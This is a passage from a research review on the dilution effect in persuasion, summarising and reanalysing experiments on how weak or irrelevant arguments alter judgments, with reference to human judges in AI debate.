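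All these experiments compare two judgements, and a gap between them doesn't show which one is wrong. In *A dilution effect without dilution*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments in which each question had a correct answer. People judged the mixture of diagnostic and nondiagnostic evidence fairly accurately but overestimated the diagnostic evidence when it came alone, probably because they filled in the missing part with something too favourable. This can't explain every dilution effect, because the people who saw two white beads already gave too low an estimate, 69.3% instead of 84.5%, and the extra beads moved them further from the correct answer. But where it does apply, a debater who gives one strong argument and stops may get more credit than the argument deserves.

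### Facts that fit the picture

If dilution depends on similarity, an irrelevant fact should weaken a prediction only when it fits the category poorly. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argued that Nisbett and colleagues had found dilution because their added facts made the person a less typical member of the category. For example, most people don't picture an idle student as a keen tennis player with a flat full of plants. In two experiments, they varied how typical the irrelevant facts were, and predictions became weaker, stayed the same or became stronger depending on the facts.

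The last of these results is hard for averaging to explain, because a neutral item can only pull a judgment towards neutral. An averaging theorist would have to argue that the irrelevant fact stops being neutral when it appears with the diagnostic one. Tetlock and Boettger's checks do not rule this out, since their raters saw the irrelevant facts alone or together, but never with the study hours.

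Studies with much larger samples have since supported the similarity account. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies, with 2,535 participants in total, that tested a prediction drawn from that account. People judged both good and bad characters less extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant details, and the effect was more robust for bad characters. The effect did not occur because the details made the characters seem more human.

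It is less clear how typicality would apply to arguments. A weak argument for an answer doesn't make the answer a less typical member of a category, though it might make the debater look less like an expert.

### The assumption that everything is relevant

Participants may also have had a good reason to treat the house plants as relevant. In ordinary conversation people keep to what is relevant, a rule that the philosopher Paul Grice made famous, so an experimenter who mentions house plants presumably has a purpose. On this conversational account, dilution is sensible because someone who assumes that a fact matters, but can't tell how, is right to become less certain.

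Igou and Bless tested the conversational account of dilution in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005). People judged a product from positive or negative information, and adding irrelevant details weakened the effect of this information. Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) report in *The dilution effect* that half of Igou and Bless's participants first read a warning that some of the information might not be relevant to their task. Igou and Bless found no dilution among those who read the warning.

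Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support at best for the conversational account. His own experiment with 224 people and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gave it no support. In the experiment, only people with a high need for structure, meaning a strong preference for order and clarity, showed dilution. Igou defended the account in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007). Kemmelmeier rejected the objections in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened* (2007), but agreed that the role of people's motivation to think was still an open question.

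Kemmelmeier's older experiments are harder for the conversational account to explain. If people use irrelevant facts because they think the facts are relevant, having people sort them first should reduce dilution. Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, tested this in three experiments with 259 people. Instructions to tell diagnostic from nondiagnostic information did not reduce dilution. It disappeared only when participants actively removed the nondiagnostic items before making their judgement. Kemmelmeier concluded that the items affect an impression as long as they remain part of it, even when people know they are useless. Removal may work because it leaves people with much the same description as those who never saw the extra facts.

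Madsen and colleagues weakened the assumption in another way, by having witnesses rather than the experimenter supply the facts. Their participants read about a fatal assault in Paris and rated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the defendant had committed it. The diagnostic evidence was that he had threatened the victim, and the nondiagnostic evidence was that he took long strides and wore bright clothes. When a trustworthy social worker reported the threats, the rating rose by 7.4 points. When an unstable drug user then described his walk and clothes, the rating fell to 1.4 points below its starting value.

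That looks like dilution that can't be attributed to an experimenter, but the drug user may have caused the effect rather than the clothes. In another part of the study, where the facts came from no particular source, the rating rose by 9.3 points without the irrelevant facts and by 4.8 with them. However, both groups ended with about the same rating, 69.9 and 69.2, and differed mainly in where they had started.

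A second study swapped the witnesses' roles and asked participants to predict a jury's belief in guilt. They expected it to reach 71.6 after the social worker reported the threats and fall to 63.8 after the drug user spoke about clothes. With the roles reversed, there was no drop. But in that version, the drug user's report of the threats had already lowered belief in guilt, so there was no persuasive effect to dilute. Using witnesses also does not fully remove the assumption that the information is relevant, because someone chose to call them. One participant wrote that the prosecution might lose credibility by doing so.

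In a discussion of Igou's *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested, as a compromise, that people may use irrelevant information because they find it hard to justify ignoring it. A warning that the details could be random gives them a justification. If Mercier is right, pressure to justify a verdict should make dilution worse.

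### Making judges justify their verdicts

Tetlock and Boettger had already shown that accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's views to others, strengthens the dilution effect. The result was surprising in one respect, because accountability had reduced several other errors. In Tetlock's earlier experiments, people who expected to explain themselves relied less on first impressions and had more realistic confidence in their predictions. They also thought harder about the evidence, and Tetlock and Boettger suspected that this would lead to worse judgments when much of the evidence was irrelevant.

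They randomly assigned 160 undergraduates to conditions. Half learned that their answers were confidential and that not even the experimenter would know who had given them. The other half expected a tape-recorded interview afterwards, about the kinds of information people use to form impressions. Everyone could fall back on the average if the information seemed useless. For the student, Robert, they received one of four descriptions:

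- his study hours alone, either 3 or 31 a week;
- his study hours and irrelevant facts, such as that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months;
- his study hours and two facts pointing the same way, so that the 31-hour student also found most courses very interesting and enjoyed intellectual activities;
- his study hours and facts pointing the other way, so that the 31-hour student found most courses boring.

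A second task had the same structure. Participants used an 11-point scale, with 6 as the average, to rate how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, abused children. The diagnostic evidence was either that he had a drinking problem and violent sexual fantasies, or that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. The irrelevant facts included an IQ of 110 and a skiing injury. The table gives the mean distance of the predictions from 6, so a larger number means a more extreme prediction.

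| Information | Grades, confidential | Grades, accountable | Abuse, confidential | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic evidence alone | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| With opposing evidence | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

When participants' answers were confidential, the irrelevant facts removed 45% of the effect of the evidence about grades and 38% of that about abuse. When participants were accountable for their answers, the irrelevant facts removed 82% of the effect in both tasks. Accountable participants moderated their predictions about Robert's grades almost as much in response to facts about tennis and cheerfulness as in response to evidence that he disliked his studies.

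Simple caution doesn't explain this, because accountable participants made slightly more extreme predictions from the diagnostic evidence alone, and clearly more extreme ones when they had further support. People who wanted only to avoid an embarrassing answer would have stayed near the average in every condition.

Participants' written thoughts suggest that some of them found reasons to treat the irrelevant facts as relevant. One thought Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial, and a third that a man who plays sport has the energy to do well. Two coders rated how complex each set of thoughts was. In the conditions with irrelevant facts, more complex thinking went with more moderate predictions (a correlation of −0.46 in both tasks). Controlling for complexity weakened the link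 between accountability and moderation but did not remove it, so complex thinking is probably only part of the explanation.

Averaging alone would not easily explain an effect this large, because the irrelevant facts would together need more than four and a half times the weight of everything else in the average. It seems more likely that people had stopped treating those facts as neutral.

The kind of accountability may matter a great deal. Expecting an interview about which information they use gives people a reason to use all of it, and Tetlock and Boettger raise the possibility that participants were preparing for the interview. If the interviewer had asked them to defend each item they relied on, they might have used fewer items. Tetlock and Boettger also expected dilution to stop when a fact, such as methane storms on Jupiter, is too remote for even a determined person to connect to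 the question.

### From irrelevant facts to weak arguments

Dilution happens most easily when the added information is irrelevant. Weak arguments have some strength, so a judge who averages could let information about house plants dilute evidence about study hours, yet still give side A credit for its three weak arguments in a close debate.

Tetlock and Boettger's supporting evidence is more like weak arguments than their irrelevant facts are, and it caused no dilution. Every mean went up, although the increases were too small to rule out chance when answers were confidential. But their raters had established only which conclusion each fact supported, not how strongly, so these facts may have been good evidence. Measurements confirmed that the weak halves in the face experiment were weak, but recognising a face takes a second or two and involves no reasons that a judge could examine.

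Nobody in these experiments was trying to win, either. Even in Madsen and colleagues' trial, no lawyer addressed the reader. *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide* contrasts research on impressions, where the source only wants to inform, with marketing, where people notice the wish to persuade and try to protect their own view. In AI debate, a judge who knows that A wants to win has less reason to assume that everything A mentions is relevant, which on the conversational account should reduce dilution. But the same judge may, like many participants in the Stick Contest, hold a poor argument against A.

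## Experiments that add weak arguments to a strong one

A clean test of averaging needs four groups of readers, who see no arguments, only the strong argument, only the weak arguments, or all of them. If the weak arguments raise support on their own but lower it when shown with the strong one, readers are probably averaging. Without the group that sees no arguments, the experiment can't show whether the weak arguments raise support on their own, so readers could instead be adding up the arguments' strengths. Most of the experiments below lack at least one of the four groups. They can still show whether a speaker with one strong argument should leave out weaker ones, but they reveal less about why.

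### Presenters add and audiences average

Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, had some people put an offer together and others judge it. In one study, 12 people decided what to sell with an iPod Touch, and 11 of them threw in a free song download to make the package look more valuable. Another 42 people said how much they would pay for the iPod as a gift, and those who saw the free song offered less. Three more studies followed the same plan:

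| What people judged | Strong item alone | With a mild item added | Presenters who added it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an iPod and cover (plus one free song) | $242 | $177 | 92% |
| Nightly price of a hotel with a five-star pool (plus a three-star restaurant) | $109 | $92 | 72% |
| Severity, from 1 to 7, of a $750 fine for littering (plus two hours of community service) | 5.83 | 5.22 | 86% |
| Generosity, from 1 to 7, of a $1,750 scholarship (plus $15 for textbooks) | 4.29 | 3.34 | 64% |

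The presenters expected the opposite. Those who played hotel owners thought they could charge $99 a night if they advertised both the pool and the restaurant, and $93 if they advertised only the pool.

A free song is worth something, so someone who adds up the value of each item would never pay less for the package that includes it, unless the song changes what they think of the other items. For example, a shopper might wonder why a seller would need a free song to sell an iPod. Weaver and colleagues answer that people have no reason to make such guesses about the fine, because the road sign states the whole penalty. They think presenters and audiences differ because a presenter picks items one at a time and asks whether each is good, while the audience has to form one impression of the whole.

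But an offer differs from a set of arguments. People naturally see a hotel as one thing, so a mediocre restaurant may make them doubt the quality of the pool. Reasons for a conclusion are more separate. For example, whether smoking makes a car smell has no bearing on whether it causes cancer.

### Ten reasons to quit smoking

*"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) tested the idea in persuasion, using lists that real organisations had published. One list, from the US National Institutes of Health, gave smokers ten reasons to quit, from a lower risk of heart attack to better-smelling clothes. The researchers showed 34 smokers either all ten reasons or only the two strongest. Smokers who read two reasons rated the severity of smoking's consequences at 6.39 out of 7 and their own inclination to quit at 5.36, compared with 4.80 and 3.90 among those who read all ten. When the researchers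 asked another 34 people which list would persuade more smokers, 88% chose the long one.

In a study of 107 students, reading the best three of a Nevada election office's ten reasons for young people to vote led to a stronger intention to vote (a mean of 6.25 out of 7) than reading all ten (5.54). In a fourth study, 223 people read an advertisement for the University of Michigan. They found it more convincing when it mentioned only the university's strong academic departments (4.48) than when it listed ten reasons, the last of which was the supply of coffee houses (4.01).

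The study with a list of reasons to exercise is the most relevant to people who judge arguments for a living. It also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. People who scored high on this trait expressed a stronger intention to exercise after three reasons (4.99) than after ten (3.66). Those who scored low leaned slightly the other way (4.21 after three, 4.62 after ten), though that difference could easily be chance. The comparison included only 54 people, but if it holds up, careful readers are more prone to dilution, much as accountable participants were in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment.

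Older experiments had used misleading arguments as the weak ones, which gave readers a good reason to distrust the speaker. Weaver and colleagues instead wanted weak reasons that were true and relevant but less impressive. They got them in the smoking study. When 140 people rated the seriousness of each reason separately, the eight weaker ones averaged 5.79 out of 7 and the best two averaged 6.61.

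These ratings make the smokers' answers hard to explain by averaging. The mean of all ten reasons is about 5.95, so adding the eight weaker reasons to the two strong ones would lower a plain average by 0.66. The severity rating fell by 1.59, to well below the level of the weaker reasons. Including a low starting impression in the average doesn't explain the drop, because it would lower the verdict on two reasons more than the verdict on ten. Either the long list put smokers off for some reason other than averaging, or a sample of 34 exaggerated the effect. The second is more likely, given the results when others repeated the study with more people.

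### Side effects that make a drug seem safer

The largest experiments on adding weak points to strong ones are about warnings. American rules require drug advertisements to mention both severe and common side effects, so a list may include both suicidal thoughts and a dry mouth. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) tested whether listing the minor side effects makes the serious ones seem less grave, in six experiments with 3,059 Americans.

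In the first experiment, 804 people heard a real 78-second commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. For half of them, the researchers had cut the three seconds that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. The people who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe, 5.43 against 5.62 out of 7. They recalled slightly more of the serious side effects than the others did (3.2 against 2.8), so they hadn't missed them. Print advertisements for three other drugs, and a bare description of an invented one, gave somewhat larger differences of 0.32 to 0.41 points.

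Across the experiments, people who saw the full list gave ratings that were on average 0.285 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (the standardised difference, *d*), where the standard deviation measures how much ratings varied within each group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.37, which makes this the best-established dilution effect involving information that supports the conclusion.

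The researchers also asked four of the groups about the overall risk of using the drug. An extra side effect cannot reduce that risk, but the long list still lowered the ratings, for example from 5.60 to 5.29 with the invented drug. This is stronger evidence of a mistake than the answers to "How serious are the drug's side effects?" That question is arguably about the typical side effect, which is milder once a headache is on the list, so someone who averages may be answering it correctly.

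The evidence is weaker on whether diluted ratings change what people do. Sivanathan and Kakkar conclude that listing the minor side effects makes drugs more attractive, but their support is indirect. People who saw the long list rated the side effects as less severe, and people who rated them as less severe liked the drug more. In the experiments where they report a direct comparison, people who saw the long list and people who saw the short one found the drug about equally attractive. A debate judge has to choose a winner, and a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation on a rating scale may or may not change that choice.

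### Obermaier and Koch's four experiments

None of these studies had a group that saw only the weak material. *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) included such a group in two of its four experiments. The researchers wrote their own arguments so that they could vary how weak the added ones were. German readers saw an invented social media post, article or interview in which someone argued for a project. They then rated the project on five scales, such as "bad" to "good", and the researchers combined the ratings into an attitude score from 1 to 5.

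| Project | Strong argument alone | Weak arguments alone | Strong and weak | Strong and moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.88 | 3.49 | 4.22 | |
| Rerouting a railway line | 3.75 | 2.70 | 3.47 | |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | | 4.04 | |
| Annual health checks for young adults | 3.56 | | 3.11 | 4.07 |

For the cultural centre, the strong argument was that new heating and insulation would cut energy use and pollution. The three weak arguments were that the large hall would get an extra window, the foyer indirect lighting and the terrace new tiles. Adding the weak arguments raised support, which Obermaier and Koch had seen no reason to expect from the few earlier studies. They tried again with a railway line. The strong argument was that it would save half an hour on each journey, and the weak ones were that the route would be less curvy, quieter and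 smoother. This time, adding the weak arguments lowered support.

To explain the difference, the researchers looked at readers' ratings of each argument's strength, on a scale from 1 to 5. The arguments about windows, lighting and tiles had averaged 3.21 and those about the railway 2.82, so perhaps the first set had not been weak enough. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and the two averages are not very far apart. The next two experiments tested it properly by having students rate a pool of arguments beforehand.

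For the swimming pool, the strong argument was an energy-saving heating system (rated 4.4). Support fell when the researchers added four arguments rated between 2.1 and 2.5, including the removal of scratches from the tiles. For the health check, the strong argument was the early detection of heart disease (4.55). One group read this with three very weak arguments, rated under 2: a free video about cholesterol, an insight into everyday life in a hospital, and a break from one's daily routine. Another group read it with three moderate arguments, rated 3.2 to 3.5, about diet, emotional stress and savings for the health system. As the researchers had predicted, the very weak arguments lowered support and the moderate ones raised it.

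The health check experiment is therefore the most informative of the four, but it had only 36 to 45 people in each group, compared with 50 to 62 in the others. Obermaier and Koch also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction and so halve the p-value. For the railway, an ordinary two-tailed comparison of 3.75 with 3.47, using their group sizes and standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Two-tailed tests give about 0.04 for both the swimming pool and the very weak arguments for the health check. The three results are in the same direction, which makes them more convincing together than any of them alone, but none of them is secure.

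The weak arguments always came before the strong one. If people move their opinion towards whatever they heard last, as Lopes thought her students did, this order should favour the speaker, which makes the dilution a little more impressive. But riceissa's impatient listener, who stops adding arguments once the case sounds implausible, would never reach the strong argument in this order. The topics were obscure local projects and a health check that few young adults worry about, which Obermaier and Koch chose so that readers would have no firm opinions. They suggest that people who care about an issue might find the same weak arguments stronger.

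### One process or two

Obermaier and Koch conclude that people process arguments in two ways. People add the arguments' values when the extra arguments are at least moderately strong, and average them when the extra arguments are clearly weak. But extra arguments could also help in some cases and hurt in others if people always averaged the arguments together with a starting impression. Under that single rule, a new argument hurts once its value is below the current verdict.

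The health check shows how this would work. Suppose readers begin at 3, the middle of the scale, and their starting impression weighs as much as two arguments. If the strong argument has a value of 4.68, the moderate ones 4.58 and the very weak ones 2.66, the verdicts are:

- strong alone: (2 × 3 + 4.68) / 3 = 3.56
- strong and three moderate: (2 × 3 + 4.68 + 3 × 4.58) / 6 = 4.07
- strong and three very weak: (2 × 3 + 4.68 + 3 × 2.66) / 6 = 3.11

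All three match the experiment exactly, but only if the moderate arguments are almost as good as the strong one. The students who rated them in advance saw a gap of 1.2 points. A different starting impression can widen the model's gap, but never beyond 0.7 unless the strong argument's value falls outside the scale. This makes the fit awkward but doesn't refute the model, because ratings of strength needn't match the model's values.

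The cultural centre results are even harder to explain by averaging. If every argument has the same weight, averaging can reproduce the three means only if the strong argument has a value above 6.4 on a scale that stops at 5. If the weights can differ, the values can stay on the scale, but readers must then have started at about 1.3 or lower. That is close to outright opposition to the renovation, which is unlikely because they had never heard of the building. However, the groups were small, so the true means could fit averaging better than the observed ones do.

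Plain adding does better than either account might lead one to expect. Let each set of arguments move readers by a fixed amount from wherever they start:

| Project | Starting attitude | Effect of the strong argument | Effect of the three weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre | 3.15 | +0.73 | +0.34 |
| Railway line | 2.98 | +0.77 | −0.28 |

Adding these numbers gives all six means. Some set of numbers was bound to fit, because there are three free numbers for every three means. But the fit didn't have to put both starting attitudes so close to 3, where one would expect people without an opinion to be. On this reading, nobody averaged the arguments, and the weak ones for the railway counted against it whether or not the strong one was there.

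Averaging can match the railway results too. If the starting impression, the strong argument and the three weak arguments counted as one item have equal weight and values of 2.49, 5.01 and 2.91, the verdicts are again 3.75, 2.70 and 3.47. The two explanations differ on how the weak arguments affected the people who read only those. If people average, the arguments raised support from 2.49 to 2.70, but if people add, the arguments lowered it from 2.98 to 2.70. Testing a fourth group that read about the railway without any arguments could have shown which explanation was right.

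Readers of the mixed set also learned about the half hour saved, so they had no reason to infer that the politician had nothing better to offer. If people add arguments together, weak ones such as a quieter train can count against the railway only if they provoke some objection of their own, for instance that a smoother ride is a poor use of public money.

### Weak arguments that backfire on their own

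Experiments from the 1990s give direct evidence that adding weak arguments can make a message less persuasive. Friedrich and colleagues (1996), in *Argument Integration and Attitude Change*, noted that the few earlier studies of mixed messages had conflicting results. They gave readers a message arguing for a compulsory final exam, and independently varied the number of strong arguments, the number of weak arguments, and how much the exam would affect the reader. Weak arguments clearly suppressed the effect of strong ones. The thoughts readers listed suggested that they had combined favourable reactions to the strong arguments with unfavourable reactions to the weak ones.

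That description fits adding at least as well as averaging, because an unfavourable thought subtracts from the total. Friedrich and Smith (1998), in *Suppressive Influence of Weak Arguments in Mixed-Quality Messages*, asked whether weak arguments reduce persuasion by making the strong ones look worse or do so independently. If they make the strong ones look worse, the effect should depend on which came first. Order made no difference, either to people's attitudes or to their ratings of the individual arguments. A message with only weak arguments made people reject positions they had previously held. Friedrich and Smith concluded that weak arguments independently make a message less persuasive. They repeated the result without asking for ratings, in case the ratings had made people unusually critical.

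Adding weak arguments to a strong one did reduce persuasion in these experiments, and the effect held up when the design changed, but it isn't evidence that people average the strength of arguments. The weak arguments came from the tradition of Petty and Cacioppo, whose standard collection includes the claim that exempting undergraduates from comprehensive exams resembles racial discrimination. Most people would hold that claim against a speaker, so it would lower their overall judgment under any rule for combining arguments except judging by the strongest one alone.

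The milder reasons in the "Top 10" lists were meant to avoid this problem, and they probably did for smoking, where even the weaker reasons described real harms. It is less clear that they did when the reason was Michigan's coffee houses, or when the reason to vote was how quickly one can find registration details online. No group read only the mild reasons, so nobody knows whether those alone would have persuaded anyone.

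### Failures to replicate

The test closest to this question in subject matter did not find a reliable effect. *When Less is More*, a preprint subtitled "Bad Arguments Can Weaken Good Ones", reports three studies of persuasion in areas such as legal reasoning and the regulation of AI. In the basic comparison, some people read a strong argument, others read the same argument and a weak one, and the researchers measured how far each group's attitudes shifted. The weak argument appeared to reduce persuasion in the first study, but the second study failed to replicate this.

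Both topics are closer than terrace tiles to what judges of AI debates might face, and people are more likely to have views about them already. If dilution were a general law of how people weigh arguments, it should have appeared with both topics, but adding a single weak argument is a mild test. In the averaging model that fits the health check, one very weak argument lowers the mean from 3.56 to 3.34, half as much as three do, and an experiment would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Replications would therefore often fail whether or not people average arguments.

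In the preprint's third study, a weak argument did reduce persuasion when it opposed the reader's initial position. This is more of a problem for averaging, because in an averaging model these readers should be the least vulnerable to a weak argument. Someone who starts at 1 instead of 3 reaches only 2.23 after the strong argument for the health check, so a weak argument with a value of 2.66 raises the verdict slightly, to 2.34. The finding makes more sense if people look for faults in a case they dislike and attack the weak argument.

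Results from marketing also shrank in a replication. ConversionXL, a marketing-research firm that distrusted the small samples in this literature, repeated the iPod study with 596 people. Participants offered $183 for the iPod alone and $172 for the iPod with the free song. The $11 difference was smaller than the original $65 and too small to rule out chance (p = 0.17). The firm then tested six other products. Most results leaned weakly towards the Presenter's Paradox, but people valued a camera at about $50 more when it came with a spare battery. The firm suspected that showing a picture of the battery had caused the increase.

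The firm also repeated the smoking study, comparing a list of three reasons with a list of ten. People who read the short list rated the consequences as more serious (6.59 versus 6.37), but the firm reports that they rated smoking as less risky (6.06 versus 6.46). That second result may be a misprint. With nearly 300 people in each group, a gap of 0.40 would give a p-value far below one in a million, but the firm reports 0.03. A short-list score of about 6.6 would give that p-value, and would mean that people who read the short list gave higher ratings on both questions.

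Setting the results beside their sample sizes gives a rough idea of how large the effect is:

| Comparison | People | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking, severity (original) | 34 | 0.90 |
| iPod (original) | 42 | 0.67 |
| Voting, importance | 107 | 0.47 |
| University of Michigan | 223 | 0.29 |
| iPod (repeated) | 596 | 0.11 |
| Smoking, seriousness (repeated) | 598 | 0.24 |

The effect gets smaller as the studies get larger, with one slight exception, as is typical when small studies are published only if their results are striking. The drug experiments, which had 400 to 800 people each, suggest effects of about 0.2 to 0.4, much the same range as the larger studies here. Obermaier and Koch's three falls are similar, at 0.3 to 0.5, but their samples were so small that the same selection could have inflated them.

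### Directing attention to the strongest argument

Several experiments have eliminated dilution, all by changing what people attended to. Weaver and colleagues repeated the scholarship study, but told some people to form a general impression of the scholarship and others to memorise its components. People forming an impression were less happy with the scholarship when it included the $15 for textbooks (4.85 out of 7 with the textbook money and 6.00 without). Those memorising the components were about equally happy either way (6.69 with and 6.44 without). The study had only about 45 people across four groups, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

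Sivanathan and Kakkar had a much larger sample. In their last experiment, people who saw only the invented drug's serious side effects gave a mean severity rating of 5.85, and those who saw the full list in ordinary type gave 5.52. A third group of about 200 people saw the full list with the serious ones in large, bold, red type, and their mean rating was 5.84.

Schulz tried the same thing with arguments in *Does less persuade more?*, a poster at the experimental psychology conference TeaP 2024. One group of readers got a single strong argument. Four other groups also got four weak ones, with instructions and layouts that encouraged them to average the arguments, add them up, or let the strongest outweigh the rest, which Schulz calls absorbing. Overall, the weak arguments reduced persuasion, which supported averaging. But when Schulz directed readers' attention to the strongest argument,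 the mixed set was as persuasive as the strong argument alone.

If this result is right, people can judge a set of arguments by its strongest one when they are prompted to. The experiment had 279 participants, or about 56 per group if the groups were equal. A comparison of two groups that size would miss an effect as large as the one for the swimming pool nearly half the time, so finding no difference doesn't mean that the weak arguments had become harmless. Sivanathan and Kakkar's result with red type makes it more credible that they had, but readers can tell a serious side effect from a minor one without help, while in a real dispute someone would first have to decide which argument is the strongest.

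Comparison with a rival seems to have an even larger effect than emphasis. *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* (Weaver and Garcia, 2018) reports four studies in which people judged a package either by itself or side by side with another. In one, law professors rated candidates for a job. Adding articles in middling journals to an article in a better one lowered a candidate's rating when the professors considered the candidate alone, but raised it in a side-by-side comparison. Law professors evaluate publications regularly, so the effect isn't confined to people who are new to the task.

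Another of the studies varied the number of mildly favourable items. Ratings of the package fell steadily with each added item when people judged it alone, and rose steadily when they compared it with a rival. If people were averaging, each further item of the same quality would lower the rating by less than the one before. If the decline really is a straight line, people may instead be adding, but measuring each item from a reference point. A middling article would then lower the rating when people compare it with a brilliant article in the same package, and raise it when they compare the package with a rival that lacks the middling article. Weaver and Garcia trace the reversal to a shift in reference points, but a test for a steady trend can also give a positive result when the true curve flattens out.

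Nearly all the evidence for dilution comes from people who heard only one side. A judge in an AI debate reads A's case next to B's, as in the side-by-side condition. If Weaver and Garcia's results carry over, the judge would give A some credit for its three weak arguments. But the situations are only partly alike, because B can attack A's arguments, while a candidate's publications can't attack a rival's.

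## Experiments that vary the number of arguments

Researchers can also vary the number of arguments while keeping their quality constant. The table shows what each combining rule implies when a side goes from three arguments to nine. It assumes that the judge starts undecided, with an impression of 0, and that the averaging rule gives this starting impression the same weight as one argument.

| Combining rule | Arguments of strength 8 | Arguments of strength 2 | Arguments of strength −2 |
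|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 6.0 → 7.2 | 1.5 → 1.8 | −1.5 → −1.8 |
| Adding | 24 → 72 | 6 → 18 | −6 → −18 |
| Counting | 3 → 9 | 3 → 9 | 3 → 9 |
| Going by the maximum | 8 → 8 | 2 → 2 | −2 → −2 |

Averaging and adding predict the same direction of change in every column and differ only in its size. Counting is the only rule that predicts nine bad arguments will help a side more than three. A judge who took the plain mean, with no starting impression, would not respond to the number of arguments.

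### Three or nine arguments for an exam

In Petty and Cacioppo's classic experiment, published in 1984, undergraduates read an editorial that gave three or nine arguments for a compulsory exam, either all strong or all weak. According to a summary in Japanese, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, some students were told that the exam would begin the next year and others in ten years, so only the first group had a personal stake. The students then rated the exam on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

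Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes an experiment in which students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students with more at stake found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three weak ones.

The explanation is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. People want to hold correct opinions but can't examine every message they receive. One person might consult a tax attorney about a tax reform plan and rework their own return under the new rules, while another might trust the official who proposed it. Examining the arguments is the central route to persuasion. On the peripheral route, people rely on cues that take much less effort, such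 as the number of arguments or the attractiveness or expertise of the source. Most people are somewhere in between, and the less closely they examine the arguments, the more the cues matter.

Examining arguments closely takes ability as well as motivation. People who badly want to get the answer right but can't follow the arguments may have to rely on cues, such as the number of arguments. This could easily happen to a judge in AI debate, since developers want debate to work on questions that the judge couldn't answer alone.

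The students with little at stake seemed to count the arguments, since nine arguments helped even when they were weak. The students with more at stake could have been adding or averaging the arguments' strengths, if weak arguments had negative strength for them. Each editorial contained only strong or only weak arguments, so the experiment can't show how a weak argument affects a strong one.

O'Keefe's objection to defining strength by people's reactions applies especially to the result for careful readers. If weak arguments are defined as those that prompt mostly unfavourable thoughts, nine of them will prompt more such thoughts than three, so this result was almost guaranteed. The definition doesn't determine how careless readers will respond, so their preference for nine weak arguments is more informative.

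Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, found another problem. Petty and Cacioppo's strong and weak arguments could differ in how likely the exam was to have some effect and in how desirable that effect was. According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, when Areni and Lutz tested the arguments, participants saw a difference only in desirability. One of the weak arguments named increased student anxiety as an effect of the exam. Students who might soon have to sit the exam could have read nine weak arguments partly as a list of reasons against it.

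An earlier experiment, reported in Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), doesn't fit well with this result. People read either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments. Those who expected to discuss something else responded to how likable the speaker was, and the number of arguments had no effect on them. Perhaps careless readers count arguments only when they lack an easier cue, such as the speaker's likability.

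Few people have tried to replicate the 1984 experiment, even though it is the source of well-known advice to use strong arguments for motivated readers and many arguments for everyone else. *The quality and quantity of arguments*, a Radboud University project running from June 2026 to June 2029, will conduct two exact and two approximate replications, then combine all the replications in a meta-analysis.

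### Length as a sign of strength

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, looked at which readers rely on such cues. They gave 120 students two minutes to list facts about protecting the environment and two more to list relevant things they had done. A week or two later, the students read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against protecting the environment.

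Each message contained three arguments, either all strong or all weak. The strong ones drew on sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and the weak ones on sources such as a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. Each argument took about 160 words in the long version and 70 to 85 in the short version, with essentially the same content. Other students had rated the two versions as similarly strong.

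The table shows the students' final opinions on a scale from 1 to 15, adjusted for their initial opinions. They started at an average of 2.18, firmly in favour of protection, so a higher number means the interview persuaded them more.

| Facts and actions listed | Strong, short | Strong, long | Weak, short | Weak, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 3.59 | 4.92 | 4.21 | 5.86 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.08 | 4.65 | 3.63 | 3.46 |
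| More than 6 | 3.95 | 4.01 | 2.76 | 2.93 |

Among students who had listed the least, the long version scored 1.3 to 1.7 points higher than the short one, and the quality of the arguments made no reliable difference. Among those who had listed the most, length made almost no difference and strong arguments worked better than weak ones. But each cell of the table had only 8 to 14 students, and the overall test of whether the effect of length differed between groups gave a p-value of about 0.16, so the contrast is less certain than these results suggest.

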